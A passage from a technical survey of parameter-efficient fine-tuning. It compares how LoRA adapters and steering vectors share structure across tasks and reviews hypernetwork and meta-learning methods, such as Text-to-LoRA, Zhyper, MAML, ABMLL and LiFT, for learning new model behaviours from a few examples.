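where all adapters share the 16 output directions and 16 input directions, and only the 16 × 16 table $C_i$ differs. If the entries of these tables are random, two updates to 96 such matrices have a typical similarity of 0.006 in either direction, averaging zero. The leading direction of 500 of them holds about 0.3% of the squared length. A study of the factors would find a perfect shared subspace, and a study of whole updates would find almost nothing in common.

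If the whole updates are similar across tasks, that would justify pooling them by moving each adapter toward the average. Shared factor directions would justify restricting each adapter to those directions, even if the average adapter is useless. In this example, that would leave 256 numbers to learn per matrix.

The adapters also learned different kinds of things. The Mistral adapters learned skills such as classifying or rewriting text, which can draw on the same abilities of the model. The document adapters stored facts, and passages about different subjects have few facts in common. The team's changes to tone and format look more like skills, so the Mistral result is probably the better guide. Running both measurements on the same adapters would show how much this difference matters. Kaushik and colleagues suggest decomposing $BA$ directly, because the variance of the stored factors depends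 on which of many equivalent pairs training produces.

### How much steering vectors overlap

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) compares difference-of-means vectors for five tones of voice in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, similarities range from −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors to 0.46 between the casual and empathetic ones. These are much larger in magnitude than the similarities between the trained document adapters, and negative similarities are as useful for pooling as positive ones.

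The overlap is still modest for pooling. In the earlier example, a vector estimated from five pairs has a similarity of 0.45 to the true one. Suppose the team also has five pairs for a related behaviour, whose true vector has a similarity of 0.46 to the target's. The best weighted combination of the two estimates raises the similarity to the target's true vector to 0.48, about as much as one extra pair would. If the team knew the related vector exactly, the similarity would rise to 0.58, about as much as with five extra pairs. Measuring a few behaviours well may therefore improve estimates for related behaviours more than measuring many poorly.

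ORBIT itself uses a joint subspace for another purpose, which is to steer toward several attributes at once without their vectors cancelling. Vector lengths in a set of personality traits differed by up to 2.8 times at one layer, so the longest would dominate a simple sum. For each attribute, ORBIT takes the difference-of-means vector and the main direction in which the pairs vary around it. It collects these axes from all the attributes and finds the subspace they span. It then splits each activation $h$ into a part $h_{\text{in}}$ inside the subspace and a part $h_{\perp}$ outside it, and turns only the inside part:

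$$h'=\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\,t+h_{\perp}$$

The unit vector $t$ points toward the attributes that the current activation opposes, with more weight on those the activation opposes most. If the activation opposes none of them, ORBIT does not change it.

Ghasemi and colleagues found that ORBIT gave stronger and more balanced steering of up to three attributes at once than adding vectors or using a trained classifier, on two benchmarks and three models. This is not evidence that the attributes share structure. The joint subspace contains nearly all the attributes' axes, so three unrelated attributes would also have a joint subspace, with six dimensions. ORBIT also estimates each attribute's axes from that attribute's pairs alone.

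Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, do separate what attributes share from what is particular to each. Their method, MSRS, averages the activations for each attribute's examples and decomposes the matrix of averages. The leading directions form the shared subspace, as many as it takes for their singular values to reach 60% of the total. For each attribute in turn, the method removes the shared directions and those already assigned to earlier attributes, then keeps the main directions that remain. It trains an intervention guided by all these directions:

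$$h'=h+R^{\top}\operatorname{diag}(m(h))\,(Wh+b-Rh)$$

Here $Rh$ gives the activation's current coordinates along the directions, and $Wh+b$ gives the desired ones. A small network $m(h)$ sets how far each coordinate moves, and training pushes it toward using only the shared directions and those of the relevant attribute.

| Method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Truthfulness (%) | Social-bias test | Instruction-following win rate | Refusal of unsafe requests |
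|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.6 | 0.608 | 0.12 | 0.491 |
| One subspace for all attributes (ReFT) | 49.5 | 0.637 | 0.30 | 0.451 |
| Separate subspaces of equal size (CS-ReFT) | 53.2 | 0.641 | 0.21 | 0.514 |
| MSRS | 56.3 | 0.645 | 0.36 | 0.529 |

Giving each attribute its own subspace helped with truthfulness and refusal but hurt instruction following, and MSRS did best on all four attributes. Its leads over separate subspaces on social bias and refusal are within the reported margins of error. MSRS also lets subspace sizes vary and uses the network $m(h)$, unlike the method with separate subspaces, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the shared part.

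The shared part may not represent behaviour at all, because MSRS computes it from average activations instead of the differences between contrasting responses. With two averages of equal length, the method keeps a single shared direction whenever their similarity is above 0.385, and that direction is their mean. Activations from ordinary text usually have a large component in common, so the shared direction could mostly reflect that the model is reading a question in English. Decomposing the differences instead would avoid much of this problem.

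### What a common starting point can explain

Adapters can also look alike because they started alike. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the gradients of the two LoRA factors are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G$$

Since $B$ starts at zero, the first step changes only $B$, and $A$ moves slowly after that. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) found that in few-example classification, the size of $A$ stayed within 5% of its initial value early in training. They conclude that with few examples, the directions an adapter reads remain sensitive to their initialization.

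If all 500 Mistral adapters had started from the same random $A$, their stacked rows would cluster around the same 16 vectors. Subtracting the average row would leave up to 15 directions, close to the "16 or fewer" that Kaushik and colleagues found. They leave the details of training to the adapters' developers, so their results do not rule out a shared starting $A$. They show that adapters rebuilt without the directions the team found perform much worse, but this would happen whether those directions were learned or came from the starting $A$, since an adapter cannot work without the directions it started from and still uses.

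A common starting point cannot explain all of the shared structure, however. Fifty adapters would be enough to identify 16 starting vectors, yet the scores of the rebuilt adapters kept rising until about 250 adapters were used. The columns of $B$ start at zero, so any similarity among them would have to come from training. The study also includes nine image classifiers that started from random weights and were trained on different data sets. Five of them, rebuilt from the directions of the others, averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. The subspace was not very small, since it took about 2.1 million coefficients to describe a network of about 25 million weights.

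The 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in the same study are weaker evidence. They all keep most of the original model's weights, and subtracting an average row does not remove these, so they would appear to share structure even if fine-tuning had changed entirely different things in each.

Because adapters are sensitive to their starting directions, choosing those directions well can help. Subedi and colleagues started $A$ from the main directions of the model's activations on the task's own inputs, then reset it once, early in training, to evenly scaled directions. This beat ordinary LoRA in 29 of 30 few-example settings with BERT, a small language model, and the advantage shrank as labelled data increased. A team could try taking the starting directions from its other behaviours, which would guide an adapter without confining it to a subspace.

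### Formats, generators and behaviour

Adapters can also resemble each other because their training data share a format. In the document study, adapters trained on questions were more similar to each other than adapters trained on text, by a factor of about three on Gemma2-2B and 25 on Qwen3-8B. The passages were the same, so the extra similarity probably comes from learning to answer in a common form. Adapters for the 500 instruction tasks may also have learned something in common, such as replying briefly in the data set's style, which would raise their Rouge-L scores. Rebuilding an adapter with another task's coefficients would test this. If the score hardly fell, the subspace would mostly encode answer style.

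A hypernetwork can introduce similarity between the adapters it generates. SHINE generates adapters with a similarity of 0.89 for passages whose trained adapters are nearly orthogonal. Finding shared structure in a hypernetwork's outputs therefore doesn't show that the tasks share any.

The variance a direction explains is also a poor guide to its effect. In the test with image classifiers trained from random weights, keeping 90% of the variance gave 80.4% accuracy, 80% gave 77.9%, 70% gave 70.0% and 60% gave 56.7%. Going from 60% to 70% of the variance added about 13 points, while going from 90% to 100% added less than one. In SHINE, by contrast, the direction with most of the squared length is the least informative for telling passages apart, because it is nearly the same for every passage.

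For classification, Subedi and colleagues measure relevance to the task directly. If the columns of $U$ are the subspace's directions and $\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ describes how the average activations differ between classes, the coefficient

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{task}}U)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{task}})}$$

is the share of those differences that lies inside the subspace. Eight random directions in BERT would capture about 1%. The eight directions with the most variance held 38% to 46% of the variance but up to 84% of the class differences. Across seven tasks, $\rho$ had a correlation of 0.93 with the gain from the better starting directions.

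This coefficient also applies to steering. When the two classes are responses that show a behaviour and responses that don't, $\rho$ is the share of the difference-of-means vector's squared length that lies inside the subspace. The earlier test with one well-measured behaviour would give this share, but the team would still need to check the model's responses.

To check this, the team would steer toward a held-out behaviour using only the part of its vector inside the subspace. They would compare the result with steering using the average vector of the other behaviours, and with steering using the part of the held-out behaviour's vector inside a random subspace of equal size. As a further control, they would compute a subspace from pairs of ordinary responses that differ in length and layout but not in any behaviour they want to change. If that subspace worked nearly as well, the behaviours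 would have little in common beyond the way the team wrote its examples.

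## Experiments with adapters trained across many tasks

Similarity between separately fitted adapters suggests that pooling information across tasks could work. Testing this directly requires training on many tasks together and then measuring performance on a task left out of training. In the experiments so far, the tasks share a network that generates their adapters, a starting point for training, or a prior that pulls each adapter toward the others.

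### How a generator produces an adapter

Karimi Mahabadi, Ruder and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks*, trained shared hypernetworks to produce the adapters for every task. Their method, HyperFormer, uses adapters that are small modules between the layers of a language model. It generates each one from the task, the layer and the position within the layer:

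$$\phi_{t,l,p}=h_\theta(z_t,\,e_l,\,e_p)$$

Here $z_t$ is a vector that represents task $t$, and $e_l$ and $e_p$ represent the layer and position. All tasks share the parameters $\theta$, so every task's examples help train them, and each task adds only 0.29% more parameters. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report better results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and substantial gains in adapting to new domains from few examples.

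A learned vector $z_t$ exists only for tasks in the training set, so the team would have to learn one for a new behaviour from the five pairs. Using a written description instead avoids this step. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) first trains a model on all tasks, with the description attached to each input, and then trains a hypernetwork to turn a description into an adapter. The hypernetwork can then produce an adapter for an unseen task from its description alone.

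Text-to-LoRA applies the same idea to LoRA. *Parametric Skills* (2026), which generates adapters from descriptions of skills, uses the same basic steps:

1. A frozen text encoder $g$ turns the description $s$ into a vector $z=g(s)$.
2. The hypernetwork maps $z$ to a list of numbers for each layer.
3. The program reshapes these numbers into the two LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ and loads them into the frozen model.

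During training, the model runs on the task's examples with the generated adapter in place. Backpropagating the error through the adapter updates the hypernetwork, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Charakorn and colleagues also trained Text-to-LoRA to reproduce existing adapters. With nine adapters, the reproductions matched the originals' test performance. This shows that Text-to-LoRA can retrieve a stored adapter from a description, which is much easier than producing a good one for a new task. If the team used this method, it would also copy the noise in adapters fitted on five pairs. Training Text-to-LoRA directly on the examples avoids those separate noisy fits. When it was trained this way, scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks.

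### Text-to-LoRA against one shared adapter

*Zhyper* reruns Text-to-LoRA on Mistral-7B-Instruct and compares it with separate adapters and with a single shared one. The training set had 479 tasks from Natural Instructions, with 128 descriptions for each. The ten test benchmarks covered reasoning, mathematics, science and coding, and none were in the training set. The last column below leaves out one coding benchmark, which has no separately trained adapter.

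| Method | Average over ten benchmarks | Average over nine |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 | 63.0 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 63.6 |
| One LoRA trained on all tasks | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 66.4 | 69.1 |
| Separate LoRA trained on each benchmark's own data | – | 73.0 |

Separate adapters, trained on the benchmarks' own data, improved the nine-benchmark average by 15.2 points. The shared LoRA gained 10.7 points without any data from the benchmarks, and Text-to-LoRA gained 11.2. Complete pooling therefore provided nearly all of Text-to-LoRA's gain, and fitting the adapter to the task description added about half a point. Text-to-LoRA's lead grew to 1.6 points when averaged over three LoRA ranks. A significance test on ten benchmarks found no significant difference between the two methods, but it could easily miss one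 this small.

The shared adapter may do so well because each question already indicates the type of task. Training on hundreds of tasks can then teach general behavior, such as answering in the requested format, without the adapter having to distinguish between tasks.

HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the remaining gap between the two methods' totals. An adapter trained on HellaSwag scored 87.9, while Text-to-LoRA scored 64.9. The adapter evidently learned something from the examples that a description does not convey. The team is in the same situation when five pairs record an editor's taste.

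The Zhyper method itself has a more economical generator. It trains one pair of LoRA matrices for all tasks, and the hypernetwork outputs only the strength of each shared direction:

$$\Delta W(s)=A\,\operatorname{diag}(z(s))\,B$$

At rank 8, this gives eight numbers for each of 64 adapted matrices, or 512 per task, compared with 3.4 million in a full adapter. The whole system has 4.2 million trainable parameters, compared with 110 million for Text-to-LoRA, most of which are in its output layer. The system averaged 65.9 on the ten benchmarks, half a point below Text-to-LoRA. However, a single fixed adapter scored 65.4, so these benchmarks hardly test whether 512 numbers can capture the differences between tasks, and the result is not strong evidence for a shared subspace.

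### Adapters for national cultures

A second experiment in *Zhyper* is closer to a test of behavior. The training data came from Reddit forums where people ask residents of a country questions, such as AskAGerman and askmexico. The forums covered 14 countries, with up to 30,000 question-and-answer pairs each. The test was CulturalBench, a set of questions about local customs, which has a multiple-choice version and a harder version with four true-or-false statements per question.

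| Method | Countries in training: multiple choice / true or false | New countries: multiple choice / true or false |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 58.6 / 35.0 | 53.9 / 30.5 |
| Description in the prompt | 64.1 / 34.1 | 62.9 / 31.5 |
| Separate LoRA per country | 67.6 / 31.8 | – |
| One LoRA for all countries | 66.2 / 28.3 | 64.9 / 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9 / 34.4 | 63.6 / 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 70.2 / 40.4 | 67.8 / 36.3 |

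On the countries in training, Zhyper did better than both the separate adapters and the shared one, as expected from partial pooling. A variant that received only a label for each country, rather than a description, scored 70.3 and 40.6. The descriptions added nothing for these countries, so the gain must come from the shared matrices and the separate strengths. Zhyper needs the description only for new countries, which have no label.

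The true-or-false scores are less reliable. When the researchers trained on broad regions instead of countries, Text-to-LoRA's average on the same questions fell from 33.1 to 25.4, while the shared LoRA's rose from 28.8 to 34.8. The multiple-choice results were steadier, but they measure knowledge of customs, and a model could correctly answer questions about how Germans greet their neighbours without writing like a German. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from five pairs, because many countries had tens of thousands.

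### Generators trained on more data

Newer generators have improved largely by using richer inputs and very large training sets. *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended Text-to-LoRA to models that answer questions about speech, training the generator on about 4.5 million examples. The generator processes every token of the instruction instead of one summary vector. It outperformed a fixed LoRA, most clearly on tasks whose form was missing from the training data, such as identifying the language of whichever speaker talks longer. A larger parameter count could not explain the whole gain.

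In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used six billion tokens to pretrain a generator that turns a passage into an adapter. They argue that generators like Text-to-LoRA miss the dependencies between parts of an adapter because they produce each part separately with a small network.

One shared adapter can also fail when it has plenty of data. In *MoEGen*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained on four medical and legal tasks together and generated a different adapter for each input. With Llama-3-8B, this method averaged 61.5, against 55.3 for the best alternative, and plain LoRA did worst. The tasks ranged from judging whether one clinical statement follows from another to summarising legislation, and a single fixed adapter apparently could not handle them all. The team's mixture of tone, refusal and format might cause the same problem.

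### Learning where to start

A generator that works from a description has to produce the right adapter on the first attempt. The team could instead train an adapter on the new behaviour's own pairs, beginning from a better starting point than zero. Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017 to find such starting points.

MAML has two nested loops. For each task $i$, the inner loop copies the shared parameters $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps on a few of the task's examples, $S_i$:

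$$\theta_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

The outer loop tests the adapted parameters on other examples of the same task, $Q_i$, and moves the starting point so that the next round of adaptation should work better:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i)$$

The outer gradient has to account for how a change in $\theta$ alters the inner step. With a single inner step, the chain rule gives

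$$\nabla_\theta L_{Q_i}(\theta_i)=(I-\alpha H_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} L_{Q_i}(\theta_i)$$

where $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss on $S_i$. Computing with these is expensive for a language model, so first-order MAML leaves $H_i$ out. The split into $S_i$ and $Q_i$ is a further cost for the team, because it leaves each behaviour with, say, three pairs for adapting and two for testing.

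Reptile, which Alex Nichol and colleagues introduced in 2018, is simpler. It trains on one task for $k$ ordinary steps to reach $\theta_i$, then moves the starting point part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\theta_i-\theta),\qquad 0<\epsilon<1$$

Reptile needs neither second derivatives nor separate test examples. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, point out that MAML also stores a copy of the parameters for each task, while Reptile's memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

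Ordinary joint training also gives a starting point, but not always a good one. Suppose the ideal weights for three tasks are $W^{*}+u_1v_1^{\top}$, $W^{*}+u_2v_2^{\top}$ and $W^{*}+u_3v_3^{\top}$, where the $u$'s are linearly independent and so are the $v$'s. A rank-1 adapter starting from $W^{*}$ can reach any of them exactly. If joint training ends at their average, each task is a rank-3 change away, so a rank-1 adapter can't reach any of them exactly. *Provable Meta-Learning with Low-Rank Adaptations* (2024) analyses this weakness in standard retraining. In its experiments, a model trained specifically to be easy to adapt with LoRA did better on unseen tasks than one retrained the standard way.

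### Meta-learning as shrinkage

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML can be understood as inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model, the same kind small-area statisticians use. MAML's starting point acts as the centre of a prior, and its inner steps approximate the estimate for a task, given that prior and the task's data.

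The case of a single parameter shows why. Let task $i$'s own examples favour the value $y_i$, with loss $\frac12(\theta-y_i)^2$. Each gradient step closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining distance to $y_i$, so after $k$ steps

$$\theta_i=w\,y_i+(1-w)\,\theta,\qquad w=1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

This is partial pooling, with the starting point replacing the common mean. Reptile's outer update then moves $\theta$ toward each $y_i$ in turn, so $\theta$ settles near their average.

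In this example, the number of steps determines how strongly the method pools. With $\alpha=0.044$, five steps give a weight of 0.20 on the task's own data, 16 steps give 0.51 and 40 steps give 0.83. These are close to the right weights for 5, 20 and 100 pairs in the earlier steering example. But MAML does not estimate the right weight from the data. If the loss is an average over examples, five steps give the same weight whether the task has five examples or 500. The team would therefore have to take more steps for behaviours with more pairs, and fewer for those with very noisy ones.

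With many parameters, the weight also depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A direction with curvature $h$ gets the weight $1-(1-\alpha h)^k$. The parameters move toward the task's own optimum along directions that strongly affect the loss and stay near the starting point along the others.

### Meta-learning from 50 or 100 examples per task

*Meta-LoRA* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied first-order MAML to LoRA with small training tasks. Each iteration picked two tasks, adapted a copy of the shared adapter to eight examples of each in three steps, and updated the shared adapter using eight other examples. The main experiment used 43 language tasks with 100 examples each, 4,300 in total, while the other fine-tuned models trained on all 325,783 examples. It tested the models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with three examples in the prompt.

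The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 scored 31.6 without training, 38.5 with the meta-learned adapter, 37.2 with ordinary LoRA on the full data and 41.8 with the best full-data method. The 13-billion version scored 38.4, 46.3, 40.9 and 44.7, in the same order. In a second experiment with five training tasks, training on 250 examples matched or slightly exceeded the average score of a strong multi-task method trained on 439,950.

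These results show that a small sample from many tasks can train a useful adapter, but they don't isolate the benefit of the two loops because the comparisons change both the training procedure and the amount of data. More data sometimes hurt performance. In the second experiment, ordinary LoRA on the full data scored 30.2 on BIG-Bench Hard with the smaller model, below the model's 31.6 before fine-tuning. An ordinary LoRA trained on the same 250 examples would be a better comparison.

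The inner loop may also have had little effect. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, three plain gradient steps barely change the adapter unless the gradients are very large, so the outer update should be close to that of ordinary joint training. Cheng and colleagues also discard the task-specific copies and use the one shared adapter for every task, which amounts to complete pooling even though training temporarily adapts to each task.

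### A prior with adjustable strength

Zhang and colleagues make the prior explicit. Their method, Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning for LoRA (ABMLL), has global variables $\theta$ that describe what the tasks have in common, and task-level variables $\phi_i$ for the model weights that suit task $i$. It assumes that the data arise in this order:

$$\theta\sim p(\theta),\qquad \phi_i\sim p(\phi_i\mid\theta),\qquad D_i\sim\text{LLM}(\phi_i)$$

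Each weight has a normal distribution at both levels. LoRA products supply the means and variances: one pair of matrices for the global mean, one for the global variance, and two more pairs for the task level. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[-\mathbb E_{q}\log p(D_i\mid\phi_i)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi_i\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(\phi_i\mid\theta)\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

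The first term rewards weights that predict the task's data. The distribution $q$ is the method's current estimate, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single weight with task-level mean $\mu_\phi$ and global mean $\mu_\theta$, the first KL term is

$$\frac{(\mu_\phi-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2}+\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{\sigma_\theta^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma_\phi^2}{\sigma_\theta^2}\right)$$

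The squared distance is the same penalty as in the normal model for small areas, with $\sigma_\theta^2$ in place of $\tau^2$. Because ABMLL applies this penalty to the products $BA$, two adapters with different factors but the same effect are penalized identically.

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of pooling. Standard Bayesian inference has $\beta=1$, but a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contributes 16.8 million penalty terms, which can overwhelm what a few examples contribute. Zhang and colleagues tried several values and chose $10^{-8}$:

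| $\beta$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 70.4 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 75.2 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 60.6 |

Too strong a pull toward the global values clearly lowers the score. The low score at $10^{-16}$ is harder to interpret, because ordinary LoRA has no such penalty and still reaches 71.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to the objective becoming degenerate, so it does not show how a well-fitted method without pooling would perform.

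ABMLL applies the penalty only during training on the many tasks. When it adapts to a new task, it drops the KL terms and takes five gradient steps from the learned values. The strength of pooling for the new task therefore depends on the number and size of those steps, as in MAML.

### ABMLL against Reptile and ordinary LoRA

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained on 34 classification tasks and adapted to 15 others. Each method took five steps on five batches from the new task, which at two examples per batch comes to ten examples. Ordinary LoRA trained on all the tasks' examples in random order. A second version trained on one task at a time, five steps each, as ABMLL does but without the global variables. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

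| New tasks | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA trained task by task | Reptile | ABMLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classification tasks | 71.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 |
| The same 15, with a mixture of training tasks | 71.4 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Natural language inference | 78.5 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 59.9 | 55.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 76.1 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 |

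On the 15 classification tasks, ABMLL scores 3.6 points higher than ordinary LoRA. Training task by task accounts for 2.9 of those points and alone is enough to beat Reptile, though some of that 2.9-point gain may come from a lower learning rate. The global variables add the other 0.7 points. They add 1.9 points when the training tasks are a mixture, 1.4 on knowledge questions, and more than six on inference and on paraphrases.

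Reptile scored higher than ABMLL on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and the two scored about the same on paraphrases and knowledge questions. With a second model, Qwen2 7B, ABMLL scored higher on everything except knowledge questions, where Reptile scored 79.0 and ABMLL 77.2. The evidence for using some shared starting point is therefore stronger than the evidence for ABMLL's particular prior.

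Zhang and colleagues used the same 15 tasks to tune the methods, including the choice of $\beta$, and to test them. One of the eight inference tasks also appears in the training list, though this affects all the trained methods alike.

Many of the new classification tasks closely resemble training tasks. For example, the training set includes judging tweets' stance on abortion and climate change, and the test set includes stance on feminism and atheism. The training set also includes detecting hateful comments about gender and disability, while the test set covers race and religion. Some behaviours on the team's list are also closely related, such as "warmer" and "less apologetic", but others have no close relative on the list.

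Meta-learning also helped when the prompt contained examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models to use such examples, with and without ABMLL. On the 15 tasks, Llama 3 scored 77.4 with both methods and 71.0 with prompt examples alone. The scores were 79.5 and 77.1 on law questions, which were far from the training tasks, and nearly equal on chemistry, at 55.5 and 55.0. This smaller gain is the relevant one if the team already plans to put its pairs in the prompt.

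### A prior learned from small tasks

Kim and Hospedales (2025), in *LiFT*, come closest to the small-area problem because their training tasks are small too. They used 137 language tasks, each with 32 training examples and 32 more for development. For the LoRA parameters $\theta_i$ of task $i$, they assume

$$\varphi\sim N(0,\sigma_0^2I),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(\varphi,\tau^2I)$$

where $\varphi$ is the common centre. This is the normal model from small-area statistics, applied to whole adapters. A centre of zero would mean no adapter at all, so the prior on $\varphi$ pulls everything gently toward the original model. Unlike Fay and Herriot, Kim and Hospedales choose the spread $\tau^2$ by hand instead of estimating it.

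Training alternates between the adapters and the centre. Each adapter moves to fit its own examples and toward $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ moves toward all the adapters. Every step includes random noise, so the procedure produces a range of plausible centres instead of a single one. The method summarises them as $K$ clusters, or prototypes, with means $\mu_j$, covariances $\Sigma_j$ and weights $\alpha_j$. The new task's adapter then minimises its own loss plus a penalty for lying far from the prototypes:

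$$L_{D_*}(\theta_*)-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\,N(\theta_*;\ \mu_j,\ \Sigma_j+\tau^2I)$$

Unlike ABMLL, this approach keeps pulling the adapter toward the prior while fitting it to the new task. A new adapter can also stay near whichever prototype suits it, so dissimilar tasks need not share one centre.

Kim and Hospedales tested BART-base, a small language model, with rank-4 LoRA in seven settings that held out different groups of tasks. The scores below are averages over the seven settings:

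| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate LoRA on the new task's 32 examples | 46.7 |
| One LoRA on all training tasks, then fitted to the new task | 46.1 |
| MAML | 46.8 |
| Reptile | 47.9 |
| Explicit prior, one prototype | 50.6 |
| Explicit prior, five prototypes | 51.9 |
| Five prototypes, no penalty when fitting the new task | 50.3 |
| Five prototypes, from adapters trained separately beforehand | 51.1 |

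Complete pooling did worse than no pooling in five of the seven settings, which is negative transfer. MAML gained almost nothing on average, while the explicit prior gained 5.2 points. A single common centre accounted for 3.9 of these points, and additional prototypes accounted for the rest. Removing the penalty on the new task lost only 1.6 of the 5.2 points, so the prior did more than restrain the final fit.

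The last row matters most for a team that already has a library of adapters. Estimating the prior from adapters trained separately on 32 examples kept 4.4 of the 5.2 points. This is two-stage empirical Bayes, which fits each task alone and then learns the common distribution from the noisy fits. It worked even though it compares the LoRA factors instead of their products.

Training on similar tasks helped only somewhat more than training on different ones. The score on classification tasks rose from 57.3 without pooling to 64.1 when the training tasks were also classification, and to 61.9 when none of them were. About two-thirds of the gain must therefore come from something that very different tasks share, perhaps how to produce an answer in the required form.

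Kim and Hospedales also tested the method that ABMLL extends. It averaged 47.3, slightly below Reptile, whereas Zhang and colleagues found their version mostly level with or ahead of Reptile. In both studies, the researchers' own method ranked first, and neither study tested the other's method in its final form.

Another of their experiments treated 152 characters from Shakespeare's plays as separate tasks, each to predict the next word in that character's lines. This is closer to learning a style than a skill. Perplexity (lower is better) was 12.13 with separate adapters, 11.27 after joint training on the other characters, and 11.02 with the explicit prior, so joint training provided about three-quarters of the improvement. Much of the improvement probably comes from learning Elizabethan English, which all the characters speak, and learning what distinguishes Hamlet from Falstaff may contribute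 little. Each character also had many lines.

### From these tests to five pairs per behaviour

The experiments differ greatly in how much data the training tasks have:

| Experiment | Training tasks | Examples per training task | Examples of the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhyper, cultures | 14 countries | up to 30,000 | none, description only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 34 | about 2,000 | 10 |
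| Cheng and colleagues | 43 | 100 | 3, in the prompt |
| Kim and Hospedales | part of 137 | 32 | 32 |
| The team | 49 | 5 | 5 |

ABMLL trains on about 68,000 examples in total, so only its new task has little data. A company would be in this situation if it had already collected thousands of examples for many behaviours and wanted to add another from only a few. The team has 245 pairs in total for its other 49 behaviours, and would need to share information across the smaller fits.

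How much this matters depends on what the tasks share. In the earlier steering example, a single pair had noise variance 20 and the behaviours had variance 1 around their mean. Averaging 34 tasks with 2,000 examples each would estimate that mean with an error variance of 0.03. With 49 tasks of five pairs each, the error variance would be 0.10, still small compared with the variance between behaviours. Estimating a common centre therefore doesn't require many examples per training task. But a generator has to learn how adapters vary with descriptions, and 49 noisy examples are very few for that.

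The tasks also differ in kind. Most of these benchmarks have a correct answer, and an adapter can score well by bringing out a skill the model already has. The team's behaviours are matters of conduct, such as how apologetic to be or which chemistry questions to refuse. Each of the team's pairs may be more informative than a classification example, because full responses show wording, length and tone, while a label such as "hateful" gives little information. But a pair also contains more irrelevant detail that an adapter could learn by mistake. Hypernetworks that generate steering vectors are trained on data closer to conduct, though they produce simpler interventions.

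None of the few-example tests directly measures whether pooling lets an adapter match one trained on plentiful data. Kim and Hospedales raised the average score from 46.7 to 51.9, but they give no score for adapters trained on thousands of examples of the same tasks, so the remaining gap is unknown. Their setup would be well suited to measuring it. The experiment would limit every task, old and new, to five examples, repeat the comparison at 10 and 32, and add separate adapters trained on each new task's full data as the standard to match.

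## Experiments with steering systems trained on many behaviours

Generating a steering vector should be easier than generating an adapter, because a vector for one layer has a few thousand numbers instead of millions. Researchers also have far more behaviours to train on. The larger collection in AxBench, the benchmark used for several scores in earlier sections, has about 16,000 concepts, with 72 example responses for each.

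The concepts are short descriptions, such as "references to measurements, specifications, and characteristics of objects". A steered response should answer the user's question and bring in the concept. The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the judge's grades for concept, relevance and fluency, so a zero on any one makes the score zero.

Most of these behaviours consist of mentioning something, while the team wants to change tone, refusal and format. The examples also differ from the team's because a language model wrote them from the concept's description. They therefore contain little information beyond that description, unlike pairs that record an editor's taste.

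### How HyperSteer turns a description into a vector

HyperSteer, the hypernetwork that Sun and colleagues built, takes two inputs: a steering prompt that describes the behaviour and the user's own prompt. It produces a vector in five steps:

1. The generator, a copy of the base model with its later layers removed, converts the steering prompt's tokens into vectors.
2. The base model runs on the user's prompt, and the program records its activations at the layer to be steered.
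3. In each block of the generator, self-attention combines information across the steering prompt. Cross-attention then brings in information from the recorded activations.
4. A small network converts the generator's final state at the last token into a single vector, $\Delta_s^x$, for steering prompt $s$ and user prompt $x$.
5. The program adds this vector to the base model's activations at every token position, and the base model writes its answer.

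Training minimises the same language-modelling loss on the example responses as when a steering vector is trained separately, but gradient descent adjusts the generator, which all behaviours share, instead of the vector itself. The base model stays frozen.

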